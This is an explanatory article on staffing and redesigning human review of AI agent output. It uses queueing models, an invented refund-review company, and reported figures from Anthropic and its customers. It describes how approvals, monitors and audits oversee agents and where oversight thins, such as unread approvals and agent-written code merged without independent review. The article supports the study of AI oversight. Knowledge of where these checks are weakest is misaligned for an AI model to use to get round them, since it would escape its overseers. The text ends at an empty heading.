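# Human review of AI deployments: adding reviewers or redesigning the work

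## What human review of an AI deployment involves

Human review of an AI deployment means people checking or approving what an AI system produces while an organisation is using it. Bank staff, for example, may approve payments proposed by an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model and other software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Engineers at a software firm may read code an agent wrote before customers get it. The purpose is to catch errors and unwanted behaviour before they do harm, or soon enough afterwards to limit the harm, and to keep a person answerable for the result.

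Agents now often produce work faster than people can read it. When this happens, an organisation can change the number of reviewers, the process they work in, or both.

### Four kinds of review

An *item* is one unit of work awaiting review, such as a proposed action, a draft, a code change or a transcript of what an agent did. Organisations review items at four different points, and the timing determines what has to wait during the review.

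When a person must approve an action before it runs, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, the agent proposes the action and waits for an answer. A mistake is still easy to stop at this point, but every later step of the task is delayed too. People who receive such requests all day also tend to start approving them without reading, a problem that practitioners call approval fatigue. Many users choose to approve fewer actions individually. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving each action, they watched the agent and stepped in when needed,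 which avoids the delay but only works if someone is actually watching.

A reviewer can also check a finished output, such as a contract or a code change, before release. The agent can start on something else while the recipient waits. The reviewer has more to read at once than when checking a single action, and may not see how the agent arrived at the result.

Other items reach a person only because a monitor flagged them. A monitor is software, either a fixed rule or another AI model, that scans activity for anything that looks suspicious. Some monitors pause the action until a person decides, much like an approval. Others record the event and let the agent carry on, so the flagged activity can keep doing damage while the item waits in a queue.

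In an audit, work takes effect without waiting for review, and a person examines a sample of it later, perhaps after several weeks. The findings usually come too late to help with the sampled items, so their value lies in what the organisation does next, such as withdrawing a permission or rewriting the agent's instructions.

The effects of a reviewer shortage therefore depend on the kind of review. Too few reviewers for approvals and output checks causes delays, which people complain about. If the shortage is in reviewing recorded flags or doing audits, harm continues and faults go undetected, and there may be no complaints for months. A manager who relies on complaints to decide where to add reviewers may put them in the wrong place.

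### One item from arrival to decision

In an invented example, a company's AI agents handle refunds and supplier payments and send 240 items a day to people for review. Twelve *first-line reviewers* examine the items and either decide or escalate each one. Two *specialists*, who have the authority to grant exceptions, decide the escalated items.

At 10:00 an agent proposes a refund of 1,900 euros to a customer who asked for it after the deadline. A first-line reviewer opens the item at 10:40, after forty minutes of *waiting time*. She spends ten minutes finding the order, the customer's letters and the refund policy (*context gathering*) and five minutes judging the case. The item's *handling time*, which counts human attention but not waiting, is now fifteen minutes. She has no authority to grant an exception, so she escalates the item to a specialist. This transfer of an unfinished item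 is a *handoff*, and it starts a second wait, which lasts until the specialist opens the item at 14:00. Her note is one line long, so he spends most of the next ten minutes looking up the same records. Neither of them would have had to search if the item had arrived with a *context packet*, a prepared set of evidence. He approves the refund without writing a comment (a *silent approval*), and it goes out at 14:10.

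The item took 250 minutes and used 25 minutes of human attention. Two weeks later, an accountant discovered that the customer had already got the money back through the card company, and spent an hour recovering the duplicate payment. That hour is *rework*, which is human time spent later on an item because an error passed review or a reviewer sent the item back. The review team's records probably don't include it.

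Using the same invented figures for the whole team, if a first-line review typically takes fifteen minutes, 240 items a day require 60 hours of reviewing. Twelve reviewers with six hours each for reviewing have 72 hours available. Their *utilisation*, the time needed to review arriving items divided by the time available, is 60/72, or about 83%. The specialists have their own utilisation. *Throughput* is the number of items whose review the company finishes in a day, and the *binding constraint* is the step whose capacity currently limits throughput. The refund spent about three of its four hours in the specialists' queue, so their step may be the binding constraint, though one item is weak evidence.

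### Throughput and quality

Throughput includes both right and wrong decisions. Suppose the first-line reviewers in the invented company stop looking up records and decide from the agent's summary, which cuts handling time from fifteen minutes to five. They could then handle 864 items a day in their 72 hours, instead of 288. The first-line queue would nearly disappear, and *review coverage*, the share of items that a person reviews at all, would remain at 100%.

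Now suppose that 12 of the 240 items are faulty, and that the reviewers identify 9 of them when they read carefully but only 3 when they hurry. Hurrying reduces the *catch rate*, the share of faulty items that reviewers identify, from 75% to 25%, and the number of faulty items that get through rises from three to nine a day. The team cannot see this in its ordinary numbers, because it knows how many items it rejected but not how many it should have rejected. Rejections might have fallen because the agents improved or because the reviewers stopped reading carefully. To tell which, somebody has to know in advance which items are faulty, so some organisations place *seeded test items*, which have a known fault, in the queue.

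Review can get faster without getting worse. If a context packet cuts the search for evidence from ten minutes to two, handling time falls even though the reviewer sees the same evidence. Handling time alone doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the reviewer looks at less evidence.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, which Anthropic published on 16 October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues concluded that human attention had become "the bottleneck for agent output" at the company. They drew on employment records, data on AI use, productivity measures, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

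Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the agent spent about 80% of the elapsed session time waiting for a person. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says the agents paused for instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals, so only part of that time was review in the strict sense.

Supervision also made up a growing share of employees' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. "Meta-work", the researchers' term for writing specifications for runs of several agents, building monitors and setting agents to review other agents, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions and do not measure how much of their working time employees spent supervising.

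Press accounts disagree about how long non-technical employees would need to read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues put it at half the work week, and Quiroz-Gutierrez repeats that. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, gives more than half the week. The news site Infobae gives more than half a working *day* a week, or a little over four hours, which must be a slip. The study's estimates by department, as Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, relays them, are far higher:

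| Department | Hours a week to read all agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. On those assumptions, the engineering figure is about 6.4 million words per person per week. Much of that is presumably intermediate output that nobody needs to read. But reviewing takes longer than reading, because a reviewer has to compare what the agent wrote with something else.

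The 80% figure is easy to over-interpret. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Without that discussion, the study seems to measure the loss in the wrong place, because an idle agent may cost very little and the loss falls on whoever needs the result.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "An idle agent may cost very little, and the loss falls on whoever needs the result."]

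Running many agents at once also produces a high figure almost automatically. If one person oversees ten agents, answers them one at a time, and reads more slowly than they finish their steps, most of them will be waiting at any moment. The elapsed time may also include hours when people had gone home. An agent that works for an hour, asks a question at six in the evening and gets its answer at nine the next morning has waited for 15 of its 16 hours, even though no reviewer was overloaded.

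The researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not. Output jumped after adoption. In the study's one useful comparison on quality, Dominguez reports that engineers removed or reverted agent-written code at the same rate as code they had written by hand in the same month and directory. That is mildly reassuring about rework, but engineers revert only the faults they notice. If they had begun to read all code less carefully, a comparison within the same month would not reveal it.

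All of this evidence comes from one company, which reports on itself and sells the agents in question. A later stock-market filing, also Anthropic's own account, is consistent with it. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026 and that engineers were spending more time directing and reviewing. There are signs of the same pressure elsewhere, such as a doubling of the load per reviewer at one software company. But few organisations use agents as heavily as Anthropic, so its ratios are a poor guide to what an ordinary insurer or hospital faces today.

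### More people or a different process

Staffing means hiring or reassigning reviewers and leaving the process as it was. People keep every decision and have time to read carefully, and there may be no substitute where every item needs a person's judgement. But the cost grows with the volume of AI output. To read everything its agents write, Anthropic's marketing department would need about three extra full-time readers for every ten employees, which a company could hire. Its engineering department would need more than ten for every engineer.

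Workflow design changes which items arrive, what each one requires and who does which step. The invented company could let agents pay small refunds without asking, attach the order history to every request, or allow first-line reviewers to grant routine exceptions. It could also start the queue with an *automated reviewer*, an AI system or fixed rule that checks items before people do or in their place. These changes can greatly raise capacity without hiring, but some do so by removing the person, and then nobody catches the faults in refunds that nobody sees. Somebody also has to build and maintain the new process, which presumably accounts for part of the rise in meta-work at Anthropic.

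A lighter load per item also does not guarantee a lighter load overall. Anthropic found earlier that human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Human attention still became the bottleneck, most likely because the number of sessions grew faster than the interventions per session fell.

Either remedy can also be applied to the wrong step. A thirteenth first-line reviewer might have shortened the refund's first wait of forty minutes, but would not have shortened the three hours it spent in the specialists' queue.

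## Finding the step that limits the review process

The refund in the invented company spent most of its four hours in the specialists' queue, but the wait may have been unusually long that day. To find out which step usually delays work, the company has to follow many items through the whole process and compare the amount of work that reaches each step with the hours available to do it.

### Mapping and timing the steps

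The map begins when an agent submits an item and ends when the decision takes effect, for example when the payment goes out. A map that ends at the approval would leave out any queue that forms afterwards. For the refunds, the steps are the first-line queue, the first-line review, the specialists' queue, the specialist's decision and the payment run. Whoever draws the map should watch people work, because written procedures tend to leave out informal steps, such as everyone asking the same colleague about tax. The map also needs a separate arrow for items that go back to the agent.

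Each item needs a timestamp when it joins a queue, when a reviewer opens it and when that reviewer finishes. These times separate waiting from handling, but the handling time can include breaks, as when a reviewer opens an item, goes to lunch and closes it an hour later. Sitting beside reviewers for a few dozen items helps correct for this and shows how long they spend finding evidence, judging and recording the decision. An item that comes back after a correction should keep its original identifier, or it will look like new work in the records.

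Automated activity can also distort review records. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) warn in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that comments written by software make the review of a code change look more thorough than it was, unless the analyst separates them from human comments.

The next calculation is the utilisation of each step, which has to be based on the number of items arriving. An overloaded team can't finish more than its capacity, so utilisation based on finished items would be about 100% however much work was piling up.

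The last task is to plot the length of each queue over several weeks. Agents that run overnight may leave a long queue every morning, which the reviewers clear by the afternoon. Different shifts might solve this timing problem. If a queue is longer each Friday than it was the Friday before, work is arriving faster than the step can finish it.

### The specialists' backlog

Suppose the invented company times its work and finds that a first-line review takes 16 minutes, slightly more than it had assumed. The reviewer spends 9 minutes gathering context, 5 judging the item and 2 recording the decision. The 240 items arrive over an eight-hour day. First-line reviewers escalate 15% of them, and each escalation takes a specialist 25 minutes. There are two specialists, and each has six hours a day for reviews, the same as a first-line reviewer.

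| Step | Items a day | Minutes per item | Hours needed | Hours available | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-line review | 240 | 16 | 64 | 72 | 0.89 |
| Specialist decision | 36 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 1.25 |

The first-line reviewers are busy but can keep up, while the specialists, at a utilisation of 1.25, receive a quarter more work each day than they have time for. They can decide 28.8 escalations in twelve hours, but 36 arrive, so their backlog grows by 7.2 items a day and reaches 144 after twenty working days.

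A thirteenth first-line reviewer would reduce first-line utilisation to 0.82, but escalated items would only reach the specialists a little earlier and wait there a little longer. A manager could still easily make this hire, because the first-line reviewers look busy and outnumber the specialists six to one, so the manager is likely to hear more about their workload.

The specialists would just keep up if the escalation rate were 12% instead of 15%, or if an escalation took 20 minutes instead of 25. Both figures are close to the measured values, so the company should check those measurements before it acts on the result. The backlog's steady growth also supports the result, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of handling time.

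### Little's law

Little's law connects the length of a queue with the time people wait in it. John Little, an operations researcher, proved it in 1961:

items in process = arrival rate × time in process

All three quantities are averages. If 30 items arrive every hour and each stays for two hours, the items present at any moment are the 60 that arrived in the last two hours.

The first-line team in the invented example receives 30 items an hour. If the company counts the items there at random moments and finds 28 on average, each item spends an average of 28/30 of an hour, or 56 minutes, at this step. Handling takes 16 minutes, so the average wait is 40 minutes. If the company's timestamps gave a much shorter wait than this estimate from counting, it would have reason to suspect that some items were missing from the log.

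The law also applies to the items being reviewed. If 30 items arrive an hour and each takes 16 minutes to handle, reviewers are working on an average of 8 items at any moment. Twelve people who each review for six hours of an eight-hour day provide an average of 9 reviewers at any moment, so utilisation is 8/9, or 0.89, as before.

The law holds regardless of the order in which people take the items or how much handling times vary. But it requires the process to be about as full at the end of the measured period as at the beginning, and the specialists' queue keeps growing. The wait in a growing queue is better estimated by dividing the backlog by the number of items the step finishes a day. With 144 items ahead of it and 28.8 decisions a day, a new escalation will wait five working days if the specialists take the oldest first. The refund's wait of about three hours corresponds to a backlog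 of about 11 items, which the specialists would accumulate in a day and a half, so the same refund would have waited much longer a month later.

### Goldratt's five steps

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who became a management writer, developed what he called the theory of constraints. Its central claim is that when steps depend on one another, the whole process can finish work no faster than its most limited step. In his novel *The Goal* (1984, with Jeff Cox), a factory manager takes a troop of boys on a hike and finds that the line keeps stretching out behind the slowest boy. He puts that boy at the front and shares out the contents of his heavy pack. Goldratt's *What Is This Thing Called Theory of Constraints* (1990) gives the method as five steps, which would go as follows in the invented company:

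1. Identify the constraint, which here is the specialists' time.
2. Exploit it, meaning get as much as possible from the hours that already exist. Specialists would stop looking up records that somebody else could have attached.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision. First-line reviewers might spend longer on each escalation so that the specialist needs less time.
4. Elevate the constraint by adding capacity, for example a third specialist.
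5. If the constraint has moved, return to the first step, and don't let inertia become the new constraint. A rule that protected the specialists' time may make no sense once there are enough specialists.

Exploiting a constraint comes before elevating it because making better use of existing capacity usually costs less than adding more. In *The Goal*, the factory moves its quality inspection in front of an overloaded machine so the machine no longer spends time on defective parts. A review team can similarly check that an escalation is complete before a specialist opens it.

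Subordination is probably the hardest step for a manager to accept. If the company judges first-line reviewers by how many items they finish an hour, a reviewer who writes a careful note for the specialist looks slow, even though the note helps the process as a whole finish more items.

### Comparing the remedies

The invented company could hire a third specialist, cut the time per escalation to 15 minutes, or lower the escalation rate to 10%. The last column shows how many items a day could enter the whole process before the specialists fell behind.

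| Change | Specialist hours needed | Specialist hours available | Specialist utilisation | Items a day before a backlog grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 | 1.25 | 192 |
| Thirteenth first-line reviewer | 15 | 12 | 1.25 | 192 |
| Third specialist | 15 | 18 | 0.83 | 288 |
| 15-minute escalations | 9 | 12 | 0.75 | 320 |
| 10% escalation rate | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | 288 |

Saving ten minutes on each of 36 escalations frees six specialist hours a day, as many as a third specialist would add. But some of the work may shift to the first-line reviewers. If they need five more minutes to prepare each escalation, they lose three hours a day and their utilisation rises from 0.89 to 0.93, a level at which waits lengthen quickly. The change is still worthwhile if specialist hours are scarcer than first-line hours.

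Cutting the escalation rate means that first-line reviewers decide twelve more cases a day themselves. This does little harm if the cases were routine and reviewers had been escalating them out of caution. But if the cases needed a specialist's knowledge, the company has shortened its queue by making worse decisions. Utilisation will be 0.83 either way, so the company can't use it to tell whether decisions got worse.

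None of the three remedies would clear the existing backlog at once. If its 144 items still take 25 minutes each, they will need 60 hours of specialist work. Adding a third specialist or shortening escalations would leave three spare hours a day, enough to clear the backlog in twenty working days. Lowering the escalation rate would leave two spare hours a day, so clearing it would take thirty working days.

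After any of these changes, both steps can keep up with 240 items a day, so the agents' submission rate limits throughput. If the agents submitted more, the first-line team would reach its limit next, at 270 items a day. Hiring first-line reviewers would then make sense, but reducing the time they spend gathering context might too.

### Telling the constraints apart

The specialists' shortage is easy to see once the company measures the two steps separately. Other shortages look more alike.

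| What limits the process | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Too few reviewer hours | The first-line queue grows from week to week, and judging takes up most of the handling time |
| A scarce specialist | Items that need no escalation finish on time, while escalated ones pile up |
| Slow context gathering | The first-line queue grows, but reviewers spend most of their time searching, and an item takes longer when its records are scattered than when the case is difficult |
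| Items sent back | The same identifiers keep returning, and reviews outnumber new items |
| A constraint outside review | Reviewers have spare time, and approved items wait for something else or few items arrive |

A shortage of reviewer hours and slow context gathering produce the same queue and high utilisation. You can distinguish them only by seeing how reviewers divide their handling time, so it is worth sitting beside them as they work. In the invented company, gathering context takes 36 of the 64 first-line hours a day. If the first-line team becomes the constraint, new reviewers will also spend more than half their time searching.

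Returned items can create a large unplanned load. If reviewers send back one item in five and every returned item comes in again, with the same chance of another return, each item needs 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 reviews on average. If a team receives 240 items a day, only 192 of them would then be new. Better instructions for the agents might help the team more than new staff, but the team would not see this if its records gave each resubmission a new number.

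Long waits can also occur at a step with plenty of capacity. The specialist may open escalations only after lunch, or a rule may require two managers to sign when one of them travels a lot. The refund's timestamps would fit this explanation too, since the specialist opened it at 14:00. If utilisation is low and the queue empties every day, the cause is probably the schedule or the rule, and hiring another specialist who kept the same hours would barely shorten the wait.

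### Testing the diagnosis

Records can mislead, so a short trial is a useful check, and it usually takes little effort. For a week or two, the company eases the load on the suspected step, changes nothing else, and sees whether the whole process finishes more items.

In the invented company, the first-line reviewers finish 204 items a day without help and the specialists finish 28.8, for a total of 232.8. Suppose the company borrows a qualified third specialist for two weeks. If the diagnosis is right, the specialists will decide 43.2 escalations a day while the backlog lasts, and total throughput will rise to 247.2. Once the backlog is gone, throughput will settle at 240, the number of items that arrive each day. If the company borrows a first-line reviewer instead, total throughput should stay at 232.8.

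A rise of 14 items a day is small compared with the usual variation in how much work the agents submit, so comparing finished items with arrivals over the same days is safer. Before the trial, the backlog grows by about 7 items a day, and during the trial it should shrink by about 7 a day.

A trial can still give a false result. People may work harder because they know they are being watched, or the borrowed specialist may leave another queue short-staffed. Specialists might also get through more cases by reading them less carefully, so the company should check a sample of their decisions from before and during the trial. If throughput doesn't change, the suspected step may still have been a constraint, but the next step may have had almost as little capacity. In that case, the queue at the suspected step will shrink while the queue at the next step starts to grow.

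### Source control at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic's engineers ran into a constraint outside review. Anthropic (2026) reported that its biggest development bottleneck had become source control, the system that stores a company's code and records each change. It reported merging an average of about 2,500 changes a day into the shared copy of its code in May and over 30,000 a day as of September.

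The September figure looks like a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average.

Anthropic used Git, the standard source control system, in which a full copy of the code includes its whole history. The history of the company's main branch alone had reached almost 100 gigabytes, and automated build and test jobs fetched code about 25 million times a day. Engineers first kept the existing system and ran several hundred internal copies to share the load. These became harder to operate as merges increased, according to the company's account quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion*. A team of seven then took five months to build a replacement, Scion, and move the company to it. Automated jobs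 now fetch code in seconds instead of minutes.

Reviewers could not have removed this constraint by working faster, and adding reviewers would have sent more approved changes into a system that was already struggling. This case also illustrates Goldratt's fifth step, because Anthropic says that every bottleneck it removes leads immediately to more code. The calculation for the invented company holds arrivals at 240 a day, but if employees give the agents more to do as soon as approvals speed up, the specialist team's utilisation may soon rise above the 0.83 it was designed for.

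Merges rose sevenfold, but people didn't necessarily read seven times as much code. Members of the Scion team still review every change to their own system, but they look at what the change is meant to do and no longer read every line. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* explains that the company also relies on automated tests that run after a merge and before the software goes into use, because a single queue that locks the shared code can't cope with thousands of changes merging at once. Each change therefore probably received less human review, but the merge count doesn't show whether the catch rate also fell.

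Three days after the source-control article, Wilmers and colleagues named human attention as the bottleneck at the same company. Both accounts can be true, since source control can limit how fast approved code gets merged while attention limits how much work an employee can give agents and check. The map needs a clear beginning and end because two teams that draw it differently may find different constraints and both be right.

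GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) argues that speeding up source control alone would move the delay to testing, security review and deployment. This is plausible, though GitLab sells tools for those stages. Over a year, its customers pushed 50% more code and created 40% more automated build and test pipelines. These figures measure incoming work and, without finishing times, don't show that a queue has formed.

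### Bottlenecks at 58 companies

Few companies have Anthropic's volume of code, so its customers may be a better guide to what limits ordinary organisations. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews about work at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

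Inc. Russia gives the researchers' count of the obstacles that came up:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Volume of AI output that people must check | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Expert review and testing | 42 |
| Scepticism from customers | 13 |
| Limits set by regulators | 4 |

Two of the three most common obstacles are forms of review. The first resembles a shortage of first-line hours, and the third resembles a shortage of specialists. However, a count of mentions can't show which step limited throughput at any of the companies.

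The researchers also assessed about 300 uses of AI. Checking cancelled out the time AI had saved in 5% of them. Other steps of the work limited the result in another 6%, and the effect was unclear in 8%. In 55%, AI increased the amount of work done or improved its quality. People evidently complain about checking far more often than it wipes out the whole gain. Checking might still have been the limiting step in many of the successful uses, since a process can improve a lot and then stop improving when its reviewers have no time for more work.

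The sample probably makes the problem look milder than it is. TechRadar's *Anthropic says leaders pushing AI can make workers feel watched* points out that the sample includes only organisations that kept using Claude. A company that gave up because checking took too long would not appear. The companies are also customers of the firm that did the research, and the estimates of benefit come mainly from interviews, with little financial data.

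The limiting step can also be outside review. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that when engineers produced code faster, the companies also needed faster code review, sales and strategic decisions to benefit from it. A software firm whose new features are waiting for a management decision won't release them sooner by hiring reviewers.

Handling time can be hard to interpret, as two of the cases show. One company hoped that AI would let it avoid 90% of its planned hiring of claims processors, but its employees kept spending more than ten minutes checking each claim, although two were supposedly enough. Inc. Russia attributes this to fear for their jobs. That may be right, but the employees may also have been finding errors that a two-minute check would miss. Measuring how many faults each kind of check catches would show whether they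 were. At another company, Under30CEO reports, managers tried to double the output of expert reviewers with an automated approval process, and considered offering the experts gift cards when they resisted. Calculating utilisation isn't enough for a plan that depends on specialists working differently, because the specialists also have to agree to it.

### Hypotheses from practitioners

People who do reviews have many theories about what slows them down, and these can suggest what to measure. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and analysed a random sample of 3,100 that discussed code review. A language model labelled the claims in each document. The researchers then built a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships. The main claim in the model is that AI can make software better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and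 how a team organises review.

The researchers describe the result as a theory "to be tested, not validated". Enthusiastic early users and companies with something to sell write a large share of such documents, and a language model may have written some of them, so the number of documents that make a claim is poor evidence that it is true. But an organisation can check several of the claims against its own records.

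Many practitioners say that agents produce code faster than people can review it. If this is what limits a particular team, its review queue should grow from week to week, and temporarily adding a reviewer should increase total throughput. Others, especially in open-source projects, complain that they receive many poor contributions. If that is the limit, the team should be rejecting or returning many items, and better submissions would help more than extra reviewers. If the claim about expertise is right, teams with the same agents and similar work will differ in how long they take and how many faults they catch, depending on who reviews and how.

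The researchers' data on public code projects show why "independent review" needs a definition before anyone measures it. The share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. That drop alone does not show that oversight returned to normal, because for 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' work receives independent review more or less often than human work depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. The invented company faces the same choice when an employee who asked an agent to make a payment also approves it.

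## How many reviewers to add, and what they add

The first-line reviewers in the invented company can keep up with 240 items a day, but at a utilisation of 0.89 they have little time to spare. Adding more of them wouldn't relieve the specialists, whose shortage limits the process today. Once the company fixes that shortage, or if its agents submit more items, it will need to know how many first-line reviewers to add and what it would get for the money.

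### The case for hiring

The main advantage of hiring more reviewers is that a person still reviews every item. The company doesn't have to predict which items are harmless, as it would with many other ways of reducing reviewers' workload.

Extra reviewers also clear surges faster. Nine reviewers who take 16 minutes an item can finish 33.75 items an hour. If 30 arrive an hour, they have room for 3.75 more, so a surge of 15 items takes them four hours to clear. Ten reviewers would clear it in two hours, and eleven in 80 minutes.

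The company could also use new staff to lengthen reviews instead of shortening waits. At the same utilisation, two more first-line reviewers would add 10.7 hours of reviewing a day. Spread evenly, that is less than three minutes an item. If the company reserved that time for the day's 24 hardest items, each would get 27 more minutes.

### Why waits rise steeply near full utilisation

A queue can form even when a team has 11% of its time free, because items arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. Reviewers can't save unused minutes from a quiet spell for later. After a busy spell, the queue shrinks only as fast as the team's spare capacity allows. When there is little spare capacity, the next busy spell often begins before the queue has cleared.

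Suppose nine reviewers are on duty (available to review). The average wait is about 4 minutes when 27 items arrive an hour, 10.5 minutes at 30 items, 21 minutes at 31.5 and 74 minutes at 33. A 10% increase in arrivals, from 30 to 33, makes the wait seven times as long. At 33.75 items an hour, the team has no spare capacity and the queue keeps growing. This is why a team can cope for months and then seem suddenly unable to keep up after a small increase in work.

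Longer handling times have the same effect as more items. If first-line reviewers spent five more minutes preparing each escalation, their utilisation would rise to 0.93 and the average wait would roughly double.

### The Erlang C formula

These waits come from a formula that Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen telephone company, published in 1917. Call centres still use it to decide how many people to put on a shift, and *Telephone Call Centers*, by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, reviews it along with other models.

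The load, R, is the number of items that arrive in an hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. For the first-line team, R = 30 × 16/60 = 8, so the work keeps eight people busy on average. N is the number of reviewers on duty, and N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N.

A = (R^N / N!) × N / (N − R)

B = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(N−1)/(N−1)!

chance that an item waits = A / (A + B)

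average wait = chance that an item waits × handling time / (N − R)

With nine reviewers on duty, A is about 3,329 and B about 1,766, so the chance of waiting is 3,329/5,095, or 0.65. N − R is 1, so the average wait, including items that don't wait, is 0.65 × 16 minutes, or about 10.5 minutes. With ten reviewers, the chance of waiting falls and N − R doubles, so the average wait drops to less than a third.

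| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Items that wait | Average wait | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.89 | 65% | 10.5 minutes | 14.2 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 41% | 3.3 minutes | 15.8 |
| 11 | 0.73 | 24% | 1.3 minutes | 17.3 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 14% | 0.6 minutes | 18.9 |

The tenth reviewer saves the average item about seven minutes, the eleventh two minutes and the twelfth less than one. To decide where to stop, the company has to put a price on delay. With 30 items an hour, the tenth reviewer removes 3.6 hours of waiting for every hour on duty. That reviewer is worth paying for if delaying one item by an hour costs the company more than about 28% of the cost of keeping a reviewer on duty for an hour. The eleventh removes only one hour of waiting, so an hour's delay would have to cost about as much as an hour of the reviewer's time. Delaying an ordinary refund probably doesn't cost that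 much, but delay easily could if a flagged agent is still sending payments while its item waits.

### From people on duty to people on the payroll

The last column of the table is higher than the first because nobody reviews all day, so keeping nine people on duty takes twelve people at work. Twelve is enough only if they all come in every day. If each works 220 of the year's 260 weekdays because of holidays, illness and training, the company needs 12 × 260/220, or 14.2, full-time posts. At that rate, each additional reviewer on duty takes 1.6 posts.

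Ignoring absences can reverse the conclusion. If the whole staff is twelve people, an average of 10.2 will be at work, and they will provide 61 hours of reviewing a day. Reviewing the items takes 64 hours, so the first-line queue would grow too.

### What the formula assumes about the queue

Erlang C describes a simplified queue. The software vendor Soon lists its assumptions: items arrive at random and independently of one another, handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), identical workers share one queue of unlimited length, and nobody gives up waiting.

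The last assumption fails in call centres because callers hang up. TechTarget's *Erlang C* warns that the formula can therefore lead managers to hire too many people. This is less of a problem in AI review, since a proposed refund stays in the queue until somebody decides on it. Handling times may also vary less than the formula assumes. If every item took exactly 16 minutes, waits would be roughly half as long.

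Other departures from the formula's assumptions make waits longer. For example, an agent that finishes a large job may submit forty related items at once. TechTarget notes that the formula also doesn't account for changes in arrivals or staffing during the period. If more items arrive in the morning, the company should calculate each hour's load separately and add any overnight backlog to the morning's load.

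Comparing the formula with the company's records can reveal such problems. The count of items in the first-line queue gave an average wait of 40 minutes, almost four times the 10.5 minutes the formula gives for nine reviewers. One possible cause is that people take their breaks together. If all twelve reviewers have lunch in the same hour and attend meetings in another, 30 items pile up during each of those hours. Clearing them takes two hours, because twelve people finish 45 items an hour while 30 more arrive. This alone produces an average wait of over 22 minutes. Staggering the breaks would cost much less than hiring anyone.

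### Square-root staffing

A rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer as Erlang C without the long sum:

N ≈ R + y√R

The first term is the number of people the work keeps busy. The second is a margin for uneven arrivals and handling times. neoprimate's *Square-Root Staffing* explains that when y is small, people are nearly always busy and items often wait. Increasing y makes waits rarer but leaves people idle more often. Lecture slides from the Technion, an Israeli university, show how to choose y from the cost of delay divided by the cost of staff.

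For the first-line team, √8 is 2.83, so ten reviewers on duty correspond to a y of about 0.71. If the load grew tenfold, to 80, the same y would give about 86 reviewers, not 100. About the same share of items would wait, even though utilisation would rise from 0.80 to 0.93. Large teams can run closer to full utilisation because busy and quiet spells partly cancel out.

Small teams need proportionally more slack. If two specialists were always on duty, spent 25 minutes on each escalation and had the same utilisation as the first-line team (0.89), escalations would wait 94 minutes on average. Setting one utilisation target for every team will therefore cause long waits for the scarcest experts.

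### Recruitment, training and disagreement

The formula treats a new reviewer as fully productive from the first day, but a company has to advertise, interview, wait out notice periods and train. If that takes five months and the number of items grows by 5% a month, 306 items a day will be arriving when the new reviewers are ready. The load will then be 10.2, so the company will need at least eleven reviewers on duty to keep up. It should therefore hire for the load it expects at the end of training. If agents' output grows as fast as Anthropic's code merges did between May and September, no company could recruit reviewers fast enough.

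New reviewers may also decide differently from experienced ones, which Erlang C doesn't capture because it counts only finished items. Suppose three of fifteen first-line reviewers are new, and out of caution they escalate 25% of their items instead of 15%. Together the three handle 48 items a day, so they send the specialists about five more escalations, which take two hours to decide. The specialists already have too little time, so hiring first-line reviewers would lengthen the queue that limits the whole process. Giving the same fifty items to new and experienced reviewers, without telling either group what the other decided, would show how far they disagree.

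Some expertise can't be hired at short notice. A specialist who is allowed to grant exceptions at the invented company has to know its contracts and have its management's trust. The company could probably fill a first-line post in months, but it might have to take another specialist from its first-line reviewers, which would leave a gap there.

### Brooks's law

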